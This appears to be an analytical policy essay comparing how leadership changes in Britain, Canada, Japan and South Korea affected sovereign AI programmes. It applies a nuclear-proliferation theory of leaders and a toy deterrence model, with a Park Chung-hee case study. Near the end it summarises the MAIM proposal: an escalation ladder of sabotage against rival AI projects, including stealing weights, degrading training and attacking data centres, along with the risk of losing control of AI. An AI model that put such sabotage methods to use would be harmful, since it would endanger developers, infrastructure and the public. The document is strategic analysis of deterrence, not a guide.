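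| Andy Burnham, Britain, July 2026 | Human control of AI and less reliance on foreign technology | Over £600 million, mostly for security | Starmer's fund enlarged, chip design added | OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 months |
| Justin Trudeau, Canada, November 2015 | Keep Canada's lead in AI research and build computing at home | C$2.4 billion, including C$2 billion for computing | Subsidised computing and a planned public supercomputer | American data-centre companies | Over 8 years |
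| Mark Carney, Canada, March 2025 | Build, adopt and govern AI on Canada's own terms | C$2.7 billion strategy; up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere | Stake in Cohere; 500 megawatts of computing planned | European Union and Germany | Under 15 months for the strategy, 19 for Cohere |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan, October 2024 | Revive chipmaking and encourage AI use | Over ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | Domestic chipmaking | American technology companies | About 6 weeks |
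| Sanae Takaichi, Japan, October 2025 | Growth and economic security | Up to ¥1 trillion for a national model, ¥387.3 billion of it in fiscal 2026 | Model led by SoftBank | American technology companies | 8 months at most |

The time a new leader takes to reach a decision is a poor measure of haste. Trudeau took more than eight years because the technology that prompted his 2024 package hardly existed for most of that time. Ishiba and Lee moved within weeks, which suggests that officials had plans ready. Carney could have acted quickly, but his strategy appeared after months of delay, according to *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026). Hymans expects fearful and proud leaders to act hastily, so the delay is slight evidence against attributing Carney's drive to fear and pride.

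### Britain cancelled a supercomputer and then revived it

The sharpest apparent break came in Britain. In March 2023, Sunak's government promised £900 million for a shared AI Research Resource and an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. It later chose Edinburgh as the supercomputer's site and added money for the Research Resource, bringing the total promised to about £1.6 billion.

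In August 2024, a month after taking office, Starmer's government shelved £1.3 billion of this. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that it cut £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for the Research Resource. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the computer. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reports that the government kept the other £300 million for the Research Resource because it had already distributed that money.

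The science secretary, Peter Kyle, later told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated funds to it, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The Conservatives answered that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both accounts could be true, since a department can underspend in one year and still have no budget for a machine that takes several years to build. If Kyle was right, Sunak, had he won the election, would also have had to find the money or drop the project. In that case, the cut had more to do with the public finances than with Starmer.

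Starmer's ministers still supported AI. A week before news of the cut broke, they announced that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers of Sunak's AI safety summit, would write them an action plan. In January 2025 the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* accepted his recommendation to expand sovereign computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. A UK government policy paper then promised over £1 billion for the Research Resource and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Together these promises came to about £1.75 billion, for the same purposes as the two projects from which Starmer had cut £1.3 billion.

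Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, blamed the cancellation on the lack of a long-term vision that could survive "political whim". The later reversal fits their complaint about stop-go policy, but it also shows how little the change of government altered the direction. Starmer probably delayed the Edinburgh machine and then had it planned again on his own terms. He also benefited from the work of Sunak's government, which in 2023 chose the site and committed the money for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. He lists its launch among his achievements in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report.

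Starmer's clearest addition was a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support and invest in British companies. He also spoke more about national control, promising in his *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* to make "sure we are sovereign" and to put British firms at the front of a technological revolution. But his technology minister, Liz Kendall, had said that Britain shouldn't try to outrun the United States or China on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* Sunak and Starmer both wanted a strong British role in AI, but neither committed the country to matching the leading countries.

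### Burnham changed the departments more than the programme

Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 as Britain's seventh prime minister in a decade (AsiaOne, *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns*, 2026). He comes from the same party as Starmer and inherited the same dependence on American technology. If the person in office matters, his government should differ from Starmer's in ways that neither the party nor this dependence can explain.

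Burnham immediately changed how the government organised AI policy. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he abolished the science and technology department that Sunak had created three years earlier. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to a new department around the prime minister. The business department took over AI adoption and frontier technologies, and the culture department took over the team that builds AI tools for government. Ball warns that Burnham may have divided AI policy among so many departments that nobody can grasp it.

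Burnham also talks about AI differently from Starmer, who had mostly presented it as a source of growth. Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international safety agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. New evidence may explain part of this difference. Burnham had just heard from the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories that systems might soon improve themselves with little human involvement, and Starmer might have reacted to that briefing in the same way.

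His first large package, in October 2026, reflects these priorities. The main security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) total £415 million, compared with £138 million for homegrown capability. The homegrown items include £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, which adds 12 percent to Starmer's £500 million. The package is also supposed to reduce reliance on technology built elsewhere, but its new laboratory for detecting biological threats will use up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

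Much of the programme continued under Burnham, who kept Kanishka Narayan as AI minister and let him attend cabinet. On 2 December Narayan announced the first contracts from a £180 million scheme that makes the government an early customer of British AI start-ups, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Arondite, one of the two winners, will help the Ministry of Defence run AI in places including the front line. British companies keep the intellectual property they create under the scheme, which gives the country some control over applications but not over the most capable models.

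Businesses also asked for much the same thing under both prime ministers. ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* reports that the government's Council for Science and Technology called for a national AI sovereignty plan in July, and that the trade body UKAI was still calling for one three months later, just before Burnham's first budget.

### South Korea kept going without an elected president

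South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Parliament impeached him within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. Lee Jae-myung, from the opposing party, won the election that followed and took office on 4 June 2025. This transition seems a good place to look for a change in AI policy, because Yoon's fall had nothing to do with AI and the two men disagreed about a great deal.

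Yet Yoon and Lee both wanted South Korea to become one of the top three AI powers. Yoon had promised this in September 2024, and Lee campaigned on it. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, dates the launch of the national foundation-model competition to June 2025, the month Lee became president. A programme of that size takes more than four weeks to design, and South Korea's science ministry had already presented a plan for a world-class national language model in February 2025, under an acting president.

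That February plan is some of the best evidence for a structural explanation. It came a month after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that performed close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The country had no elected president able to act on a personal sense of the nation, but the government responded anyway. But acting leaders have beliefs too, and ministers Yoon had appointed may have been carrying out his wishes.

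Lee's government ran the project as a contest with public chips as the prize. It selected five teams at first, and four were competing in the second round, which ended on 18 August 2026. The ministry gave 40 points out of 100 for benchmark tests, 35 for expert judgements and 25 for users' ratings. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability, put the four models in this order:

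| Team | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

Motif objected that its model had the highest benchmark score but the lowest overall result, and asked for the detailed marks (Lee Gyu-lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026). The ministry defended its weighting. The expert and user scores could reasonably favour a slightly weaker model that companies can use, and Upstage's model won praise for running on Korean-designed chips and in real services. But removing the strongest model makes more sense for a government that wants useful national technology than for one trying to reach the frontier.

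OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the gap between the best Korean model and the world's best had narrowed from 19 points to 16 since the first round. Motif's model scored 47, so the world leader must have scored about 63. The project originally aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of leading models, or about 60 on this index. Upstage's 37 is 59 percent of the leader's score, though the ministry may measure its target differently. South Korea still ranked third by its best model, behind the United States and China, so Lee could claim to have met the goal he shared with Yoon.

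The government planned to supply the surviving teams with about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first. But by late September it was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the project would continue alongside a new frontier programme. The Korea Times expects two finalists to be chosen in February 2027, a month before the frontier work is due to begin.

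Lee plausibly made the effort faster and larger. His government turned a plan into a competition almost immediately, announced US$75 billion for sovereign AI and proposed 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model. It is less clear that the frontier programme's ambition came from him, since officials attribute it to the arrival of Claude Mythos. A successor from Yoon's own party would have received the same advice from the same ministry.

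### Carney made a larger bet and looked to Europe

Trudeau and Carney both led Liberal governments, and their main AI programmes were similar in size. Trudeau announced C$2.4 billion for AI in April 2024. Carney's strategy of June 2026 started with C$2.7 billion, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). That is one-eighth more, before adjusting for inflation. Carney also took over ideas from Trudeau's government, which had planned a public AI supercomputer and a fund to help companies pay for computing.

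That supercomputer shows how slowly an inherited project can move. It now has a C$890 million programme, but in late October 2026 the government still hadn't chosen an organisation to lead it, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. The computing fund is in operation and pays half of a company's computing costs, or 80 percent if the company uses a Canadian provider, says Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, in Imprint's *Federal Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation talks jobs and AI* (2026).

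The purchase of Cohere shares is a clearer break from Trudeau's approach. His C$240 million helped the company obtain computing capacity, whereas Carney's C$1.6 billion makes the state a part-owner, with more to gain or lose depending on how Cohere does. The public can't easily judge the deal, and Solomon explains in BetaKit's *Q&A* why taxpayers shouldn't expect to learn much more about its terms.

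Carney's budget of 5 November 2026 promised Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing. The government could buy computing capacity and resell it to smaller companies (an "offtake" agreement), or guarantee part of the financing so that private investors will build (a "backstop"). Solomon said ministers had not yet chosen the exact method. The 500 megawatts is therefore a target that public guarantees might help reach, and nobody yet knows how much public money this will take.

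Carney also changed Canada's choice of partners. Canada joined Europe's shared supercomputing network, which gives its researchers and companies a chance to use JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany. The Canadian and German governments are investing C$150 million and €100 million respectively in LawZero, a Montréal organisation that works on safe AI. Cohere is in effect taking over Aleph Alpha, Germany's leading AI company. Canada and the European Commission also plan a new data cable, because about 80 percent of Canadian internet traffic passes through the United States.

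BetaKit has also reported Carney's remarks about pulling away from American-controlled technology such as the Starlink satellite service. His partners are consistent with his rhetoric, which makes it more likely that he means it. But Trudeau left office a few weeks into the dispute over President Donald Trump's second-term tariffs on Canada, so we can't know whether he would have turned to Europe too, though he had good reason to.

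### Japan moved from chips to a national model

When Takaichi replaced Ishiba in October 2025, Japan's ruling party and ageing workforce stayed the same. She has since funded a national AI model on a scale that Ishiba did not. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, puts the support at up to ¥1 trillion over five years for a consortium led by the technology investor SoftBank. Later payments depend on the consortium's progress.

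The model is a small part of a larger investment plan. In June 2026 Takaichi presented a roadmap for ¥370 trillion of public and private investment, which The Business Times' *Japan’s PM Takaichi unveils 370 trillion yen long-term spending plan* (2026) calls a key step in setting her own economic policy. Korsunsky's commentary *Ставка на будущее* (2026) says that the plan runs for 14 years and sets aside ¥101.6 trillion for AI and chips, and that the state should provide a little under half of the ¥370 trillion. If the state pays the same share of the AI and chip investment, that will come to roughly ¥3.5 trillion a year.

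Korsunsky adds that Japan had already allocated about ¥7.2 trillion to chips and AI since 2021, about ¥1.4 trillion a year. Ishiba's promise of more than ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030 kept spending at about the same rate. Takaichi's plan would therefore more than double annual spending, but most of the money would be spent when somebody else is probably prime minister, so a promise for 2040 requires little of her now.

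Her more immediate decisions will be better evidence. On 1 October 2026 she ordered an action plan for AI use by the end of the year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use*. Five weeks later shares in AI and chip companies fell sharply, which threatened tax revenue. The Standard's *Japan to tap proceeds from BOJ asset sales* (2026) reports that she responded by turning to a new source of money for her investment projects, the central bank's sales of share funds. If she keeps spending while governments in a similar position cut back, that would be stronger evidence of her influence than a spending increase during a boom.

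### The shocks that reached all four countries

Every government could see what ChatGPT did after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, but leaders responded at different times. Sunak promised money for supercomputing within four months, Trudeau's package came after sixteen months, Yoon set his goal after almost two years, and Ishiba made his promise two months later. Differences between the leaders could explain the timing, but so could budgets and existing plans. An independent review of British computing was under way before ChatGPT appeared, so Sunak already had a proposal.

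The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is a more plausible explanation for South Korea's AI drive than for those of other countries. Starmer published his action plan a week before the release, so DeepSeek can't have caused his promise to increase computing capacity twentyfold. Trudeau had already announced that he would resign. Japan introduced a bill to promote AI that February, but its officials had been preparing it for months.

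American trade policy affected the four countries unequally. In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration issued a rule that sorted countries into groups for access to advanced chips and placed Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in the most favoured group. Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May, before most of it took effect. The tariffs Trump announced that spring were a more direct threat, especially to Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States. Canada then made the clearest move away from American partners, as a structural explanation would predict.

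The shocks of 2026 were more uniform. In April Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to an early version of Claude Mythos, and in June the US government ordered it to temporarily cut off foreigners' access to its best models. In August South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Mythos 5, the Chinese model Kimi K3 and the arrival of export controls had made a strong national model more urgent for security and economic sovereignty.

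All four governments made large commitments that year, several of them close together:

- 4 June: Carney presented Canada's AI strategy.
- 8 June: Starmer announced a sovereign computing strategy and £1.1 billion for the chip industry.
- Late June: Takaichi presented her investment roadmap.
- August to October: Lee's government developed its frontier programme.
- October: Burnham's government announced its package, and Carney the Cohere stake.

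In June, Carney had been in office for almost 15 months, Starmer for 23 and Takaichi for eight. They made their decisions in the same month but at very different points in their time in office. A common cause explains this better than a coincidence of personal convictions. The June order came too late to prompt Carney or Starmer. The restricted release in April and the general rise in AI capabilities are more plausible causes.

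Even so, routine may partly explain the dates. London Tech Week takes place every June, and Japanese governments usually publish their economic plans around then. Carney's strategy was late, so it might easily have come out months earlier. Commitments made at unusual times would be stronger evidence of a common shock.

### Elections, timing and too few cases

The shocks may also have affected who became leader, which brings back the selection problem. This is plainest in Canada, where the Liberals picked Carney in March 2025 and voters kept him in office that April, while Trump was imposing tariffs and talking about making Canada the fifty-first American state. A public that felt threatened by the United States was likely to want a prime minister who would stand up to it, and likely to support Canadian control of technology whoever was in office. Carney could then appear to have caused the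 policy when the threat had produced both the policy and his victory.

Takaichi's party members knew her as a former minister for economic security when they chose her as leader. If they already wanted Japan to depend less on other countries, they may have chosen her partly for that reason. This objection applies less to Britain and South Korea, because Starmer won mainly on discontent with fourteen years of Conservative government and Lee won after Yoon's attempt at martial law. But both elections also brought a different party to power, so we can't separate the leader's effect from the party's.

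Parties also adapt to the same shocks. An opposition that expects to govern may adopt a popular AI policy before the election, and a change of government then brings no break in policy. Lee and Yoon both aimed to put South Korea in the top three in AI, perhaps because no serious candidate could promise voters a lower place. Leaders may still have influence when parties agree, since a leader may have persuaded the other side.

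Four countries are also too few to tell a leader's influence from coincidence. Suppose any government has a 90 percent chance of increasing its AI spending over two years, whoever leads it. The chance that spending rises in all four countries after a change of leader is then about 66 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so four increases would be almost no evidence of a leader's influence. Only a cut would be surprising, and the one clear cut, in Britain in 2024, lasted less than a year.

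Five measures for four countries also give 20 chances to find a break, and anyone looking for breaks will find several. Changes of partner or rhetoric are especially easy to find after the fact. A fairer test would use one measure chosen in advance, such as public money actually spent on domestic models and computing as a share of the economy. It would track that measure across dozens of changes of leader, and over the same years in countries that kept the same leader. The most useful cases would be sudden deaths in office, which Jones and Olken used to study economic growth, and perhaps resignations for reasons unrelated to technology.

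The new leaders in these four countries largely shared their predecessors' aims, and their influence is easiest to see in how they pursued those aims. Carney bought shares and turned towards Europe, Starmer delayed a computer and then paid for one, and Lee had companies compete against each other. No change of leader led a government to abandon sovereign AI or created enthusiasm for it in a country that had shown no interest.

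## Whether fearful and proud leaders are harder to deter

National AI programmes tend to survive a change of leader, so a foreign power that objects to a programme can't count on the next election to end it. It has to influence the leader in office or obstruct the project. Hymans' theory explains why leaders choose to pursue nuclear weapons, and any conclusions about how to stop them are inferences from it.

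### Why threats might fail

Oppositional nationalists seem hard to deter because they decide quickly and see the decision as expressing what the nation is. Such a leader may hardly consider the penalties, and pride also makes failure look unlikely.

A threat can even make the project more attractive, because launching a programme against foreign opposition demonstrates more independence than launching one unopposed. In *Leaders’ national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, Hymans expects heavy-handed foreign pressure to make sportsmanlike nationalists emphasise the self-expressive side of their nuclear policy. Oppositional nationalists are just as proud, so they may well react the same way. If the threat comes from the country they fear, it also confirms the danger that made them want the weapon.

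An illustrative model combines these effects. A leader launches a programme if

pB + E + rS > C + qS

where:

- pB is the expected benefit, meaning the benefit of success (B) multiplied by the leader's estimate of the chance of success (p)
- E is the value of launching as an act of self-expression
- C is the programme's cost
- S is the size of the threatened penalty, and q is how likely the leader thinks it is
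- r is the extra satisfaction of defiance for each unit of penalty threatened

Suppose pB is 40, C is 30 and q is 0.5. A leader who doesn't care about self-expression or defiance expects to gain 10 from launching. Each unit of threatened penalty reduces that gain by 0.5, so a penalty of 20 is enough to deter this leader. The table shows how the required penalty changes for prouder leaders.

| Value of self-expression (E) | Value of defiance (r) | Penalty needed |
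|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 120 |
| 20 | 0.5 | No penalty works |

In the third row, the pleasure of defiance cancels half the deterrent effect of each unit of the penalty, so the penalty has to be twice as large as in the second row. When r equals q, a bigger threat has no effect, and when r exceeds q, it makes a launch more likely.

Judging by the model, a foreign government should make its threats more certain before it makes them larger. If the leader in the third row comes to believe that the penalty is 90 percent likely, the size needed to deter the leader falls from 120 to about 46.

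Outsiders could also easily misread a proud leader. Suppose B is 80 and the leader puts the chance of success at one half, so the expected benefit is 40. If pride raises that estimate to three-quarters, the expected benefit rises to 60, and the penalty needed to deter the leader is 60 even if E and r are zero. The leader then behaves like one who still puts the chance at one half but values self-expression at 20. Evidence about the project's difficulties might change the overconfident leader's mind, but it would do little to sway one who wants to make a gesture.

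The numbers are invented, and Hymans doubts that any leader could make such a calculation for a nuclear weapon. The value of defiance is also unlikely to grow steadily with the penalty. A prime minister might enjoy defying a tariff but not a naval blockade. If r falls towards zero as the penalty becomes severe, a large enough threat will deter even a very proud leader.

### Biases that any leader may have

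Overestimating one's chances is not peculiar to oppositional nationalists. The political psychologist Rose McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, describes four common biases that can undermine nuclear deterrence:

- *Overconfidence* means being more confident than accurate. In experimental war games, the more overconfident players were also more likely to attack.
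- The *planning fallacy* is the habit of underestimating how long one's own tasks will take. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win his war in Ukraine in three days.
- The *illusion of validity* makes people trust a prediction because it fits a coherent story or a personal impression. Donald Trump said that Chinese military exercises around Taiwan in late 2025 did not worry him, citing his great relationship with President Xi Jinping.
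- The *prominence effect* appears when people have to justify a choice. They put their own safety above almost everything else, so a leader can defend enormous harm to others as national security.

In the model, overconfidence raises p and the planning fallacy lowers C. The illusion of validity can lower q if a leader feels sure that a foreign counterpart would never carry out a threat. The prominence effect raises B for anything a leader can present as protecting the nation.

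McDermott thinks these biases do the most harm under personalist leaders, who face few institutional limits and choose advisers for loyalty over competence. She recommends appointing a devil's advocate, breaking plans into steps and rehearsing checklists before a crisis, but expects personalist leaders to be the least willing to do so. Democratic leaders can avoid criticism too. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter held the decisive meetings on rescuing American hostages in Iran when his secretary of state, who opposed the mission, could not attend.

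Her article is about the use of nuclear weapons and the risk of war between nuclear powers, so applying it to a decision to start a programme is an inference. It also suggests that some leaders are hard to deter for a different reason, the type of regime they lead. A personalist ruler with no special fear or pride could still ignore a threat, while an oppositional nationalist with an argumentative cabinet might take it seriously. To show that a leader's idea of the nation makes the difference, a researcher would have to compare oppositional nationalists with other leaders under the same kind of regime.

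### Why threats might work

Fear can make a leader easier to influence. Hymans expects oppositional nationalists to accept a superpower's protection while they work on their own bomb. The superpower can then threaten to withdraw it, and a frightened leader will find that threat hard to ignore. This leverage is greatest when the bomb is still years away and the leader has no substitute for the protection.

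Even if threats fail to prevent the decision, other people can still stop the programme, as William McMahon did in Australia after John Gorton lost office. But escalation of commitment and bureaucratic momentum should make a launch harder to reverse than to prevent.

### Park Chung-hee's fear of abandonment

South Korea's Park Chung-hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, started a secret nuclear weapons programme and then suspended it under American pressure. As an illustration, he can be read as an oppositional nationalist towards North Korea.

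Park Chung Hee had good reason to be afraid. North Korean commandos raided his official residence in January 1968, and the North seized an American naval vessel, the USS *Pueblo*, that same week. In 1974 a pro-North assassin killed his wife. Hayes, Moon and Bruce (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, add that Washington's weak response to such attacks made Park doubt American protection.

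American policy deepened the doubt. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. The historian Se Young Jang, cited in Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017), calls this a major catalyst of Park's decision. Hayes and colleagues, drawing on a 1978 CIA report, give more weight to Nixon's 1971 approach to China, made without consulting Seoul. In both accounts, Park feared that the United States would sacrifice South Korea to its wider interests.

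Any South Korean president might have had this fear. Ellen Park, who attributes the programme partly to the president's appetite for risk, objects that American troops also left in the 1950s and early 1990s, yet no other president pursued the bomb. The contrast is less sharp than she suggests. Burr reports that Syngman Rhee, South Korea's first president, wanted a nuclear capability and in the late 1950s supported research whose long-term goal was a weapon.

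Park's policy of "self-reliant national defence" showed pride, and under it he also built up a domestic arms industry. Hayes and colleagues conclude that he wanted nuclear weapons mostly for political and symbolic reasons. But he was also reacting to the withdrawal of US troops, and Washington was urging South Korea to depend more on its own forces.

### A slow decision with little study

Park's decision only partly fits Hymans' prediction of haste. Members of his cabinet discussed a nuclear weapons programme as early as 1969. In May 1972 South Korean scientists visited France to arrange to buy reprocessing technology, according to the chronology in *After Détente* (Ostermann and Person, 2011). Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, from used reactor fuel. The CIA concluded that Park alone gave the order to proceed in late 1974, although Burr dates the start of the secret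 effort, Project 890, to the early 1970s.

Park took five years to move from the first discussions to the order, but he did not use that time to examine whether nuclear weapons were worth having. The CIA found that nobody had ever written a study of their advantages and disadvantages, and it described the planning as "erratic, even haphazard".

*South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes how the country's weapons programme was supposed to work. Canada would supply heavy-water power reactors and a research reactor, both better suited to making weapons-grade plutonium than the more common light-water type, and a French company would supply the reprocessing technology. Park reportedly told journalists that he had ordered bombs to be ready by 1977. American intelligence first thought a bomb was possible by 1980, and the estimate in an official study in January 1975 was within ten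 years.

### How Washington stopped him

South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, partly because Canada required it before selling a reactor. Hymans expects an oppositional nationalist to ratify when he sees the treaty as a quick way to obtain technology. That June, Park told the *Washington Post* that his country would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost American nuclear protection. *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers* says the interview alarmed the White House, which then applied substantial pressure. Park presented a bomb programme as something he might start later, though the CIA believed he had already authorised one.

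The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted a "direct, early, and firm" approach, and asked ministers to cancel the French plant. They refused in September 1975 and again that autumn. They insisted that the plant was for research and complained that Japan, which had not yet joined the treaty, was buying a much larger one. Sneider concluded that this unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". Inspections would not have satisfied Washington, which objected to any plutonium plant on the Korean peninsula.

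The United States had considerable leverage over South Korea. A State Department memorandum in the National Security Archive proposed warning Seoul that if it went ahead with the French reprocessing plant, it would lose US$249 million in credits for a nuclear power reactor and put future nuclear cooperation at risk. The memorandum also proposed refusing permission to reprocess American fuel. South Korea's ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter. American officials told him it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, enough for about three bombs of the kind dropped on Nagasaki. He called the point "devastating" and admitted that his government might have to cancel.

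Henry Kissinger's advisers suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing. They recommended more pressure, but kept in reserve a moratorium that would let Park back down without losing face. In the model, a private threat and a dignified way out both reduce the value of defiance. Washington also tried to persuade the suppliers, and France was willing to see the contract cancelled if somebody compensated the company.

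Park ended the negotiations with France in January 1976 and suspended Project 890 that December. Several things had changed by then:

- *The bomb seemed less necessary.* In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers in a dispute over pruning a tree in the border zone. The United States sent warships and daily bomber flights, a stronger response than Park had expected.
- *Success looked less likely.* The French, Canadian and Belgian deals had all collapsed, and the CIA thought the warhead team had made little progress because of "internal squabbling and technical incompetence".
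- *The threats became more believable.* Park's staff had compared South Korea with Israel and expected Washington eventually to tolerate a Korean bomb. American officials then told senior South Koreans directly that the programme endangered the alliance.

Hayes and colleagues give most credit to the displays of American commitment, and some to the threat to withdraw support for nuclear power. Kwanghoon Han, in *The Failed Plan*, complains that earlier research described American influence on South Korea without fully explaining which policies worked. Reassurance, threats and technical failure all pushed Park toward retreat in under two years, so we can't tell from his case which of them would have been enough alone.

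### What continued after 1976

The CIA reported in June 1978 that it had no evidence that South Korea was currently working on weapon design, uranium enrichment, reprocessing or stockpiling. But Park had let missile development resume in September 1977. Some researchers also wanted to continue work on high explosives, so that South Korea could resume its nuclear weapons program later.

A change in American policy helps explain this. In January 1977 Carter, who had just become president, ordered a plan to withdraw American nuclear weapons and another army division from South Korea. By May, South Korean officials and newspapers were openly discussing a nuclear option. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* says that activity continued partly in response to the planned withdrawal. Two White House aides had warned in July 1975 that cancelling the French plant would not remove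 Park's basic reasons for wanting a bomb. History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted* recounts that Carter's own advisers resisted the troop withdrawals, as did Park, who lectured him at a summit in June 1979. An assassin killed Park that October.

Park's case is strong evidence that a frightened and proud leader can back down, but weaker evidence that his enemy could have deterred him. He backed down under threats from the United States, his protector, which could offer him safety as well as take it away. North Korean threats were one of the reasons he wanted the bomb.

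### When the leader is the obstacle

A leader who boldly orders a programme will not necessarily get a capable one. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans argues that political interference slows nuclear weapons projects because scientists and engineers need freedom to set realistic targets, report failures and manage their own work. Leaders who treat the project as a personal tool take away that freedom, especially in states with weak institutions.

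Project 890 fits the argument well. Park insisted on overseeing it from his own office, and the CIA blamed this arrangement for "a host of managerial deficiencies". The defence research agency exaggerated its abilities in order to win money, and the CIA described the research institutes as "unguided rockets". Park gave a senior aide responsibility for overhauling nuclear research only after he had cancelled the project, and the aide did so by sending proposals to the cabinet for approval.

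Foreign governments may therefore have more time than a leader's announcements suggest. They should also be careful about attacking a badly run project, since an outside enemy might unite quarrelling scientists. But Hymans' argument about interference doesn't depend on which of his types of leader is in power. Although pride may make interference worse by making leaders inattentive to how officials carry out a policy, a sportsmanlike nationalist with absolute power could ruin a project just as thoroughly.

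The argument applies best to AI programmes that the state runs itself. A leader might choose developers for their loyalty, or order them to release a model by a national holiday. The argument applies less to governments that rely on established companies, because those companies have managers, customers and competitors to keep them realistic.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

The best-known proposal for deterring a dangerous AI project is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur who now leads Meta's AI work. They expect that if a state tries to dominate others through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

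Their reasoning is that rivals lose whether the project goes well or badly. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can impose its will on everyone else. Rivals will therefore act before the project is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. secretly degrading the training of a model or stealing its weights
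3. openly attacking data centres or their power plants with computer code
4. bombing data centres or power plants
5. attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI

They think defence is impractical. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments tell one another how they would escalate their responses, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Inspectors could then tell whether a data centre is being used to try to build superintelligence or only to run chatbots.

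This kind of deterrence relies on making the project fail, while trade sanctions punish a project that may still succeed. In the model, sabotage lowers p, the chance of success. With a benefit of 80, a cost of 30, a self-expression value of 20 and no other penalty, the leader holds back only if they believe that chance is one in eight or less. If self-expression is worth more than 30, the leader launches even when certain of failure. The saboteurs might still stop the project by carrying out the attack, but the threat would have failed to deter the leader.

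Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that MAIM requires limiting destabilising AI to "rational actors", and propose keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes. Hymans' work exposes a gap in this plan, since his oppositional nationalists are not mad and one could easily lead a great power that already has the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns about ordinary officials, recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggesting that governments in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent of losing control rather than fall behind. Someone willing to take that risk may also be willing to risk a damaged data centre.

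Fear in the government making the threat is also dangerous. Under MAIM, leaders must watch a rival's computers and decide which projects warrant an attack. Hymans expects frightened leaders to overestimate threats and miss ambiguity, so an oppositional leader might mistake a large commercial data centre for a bid for world domination. Inspections would help only if the leader believed the inspectors.

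### What the critics dispute

Critics doubt several of the conditions MAIM depends on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the main governments would need to share basic beliefs before threats could slow AI without escalation. A leader who doesn't believe in superintelligence, for example, will see a foreign attack on a data centre as plain aggression. The paper adds that sabotage may do too little damage, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make any such arrangement temporary. It does not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to war and would leave less time to solve technical safety problems.

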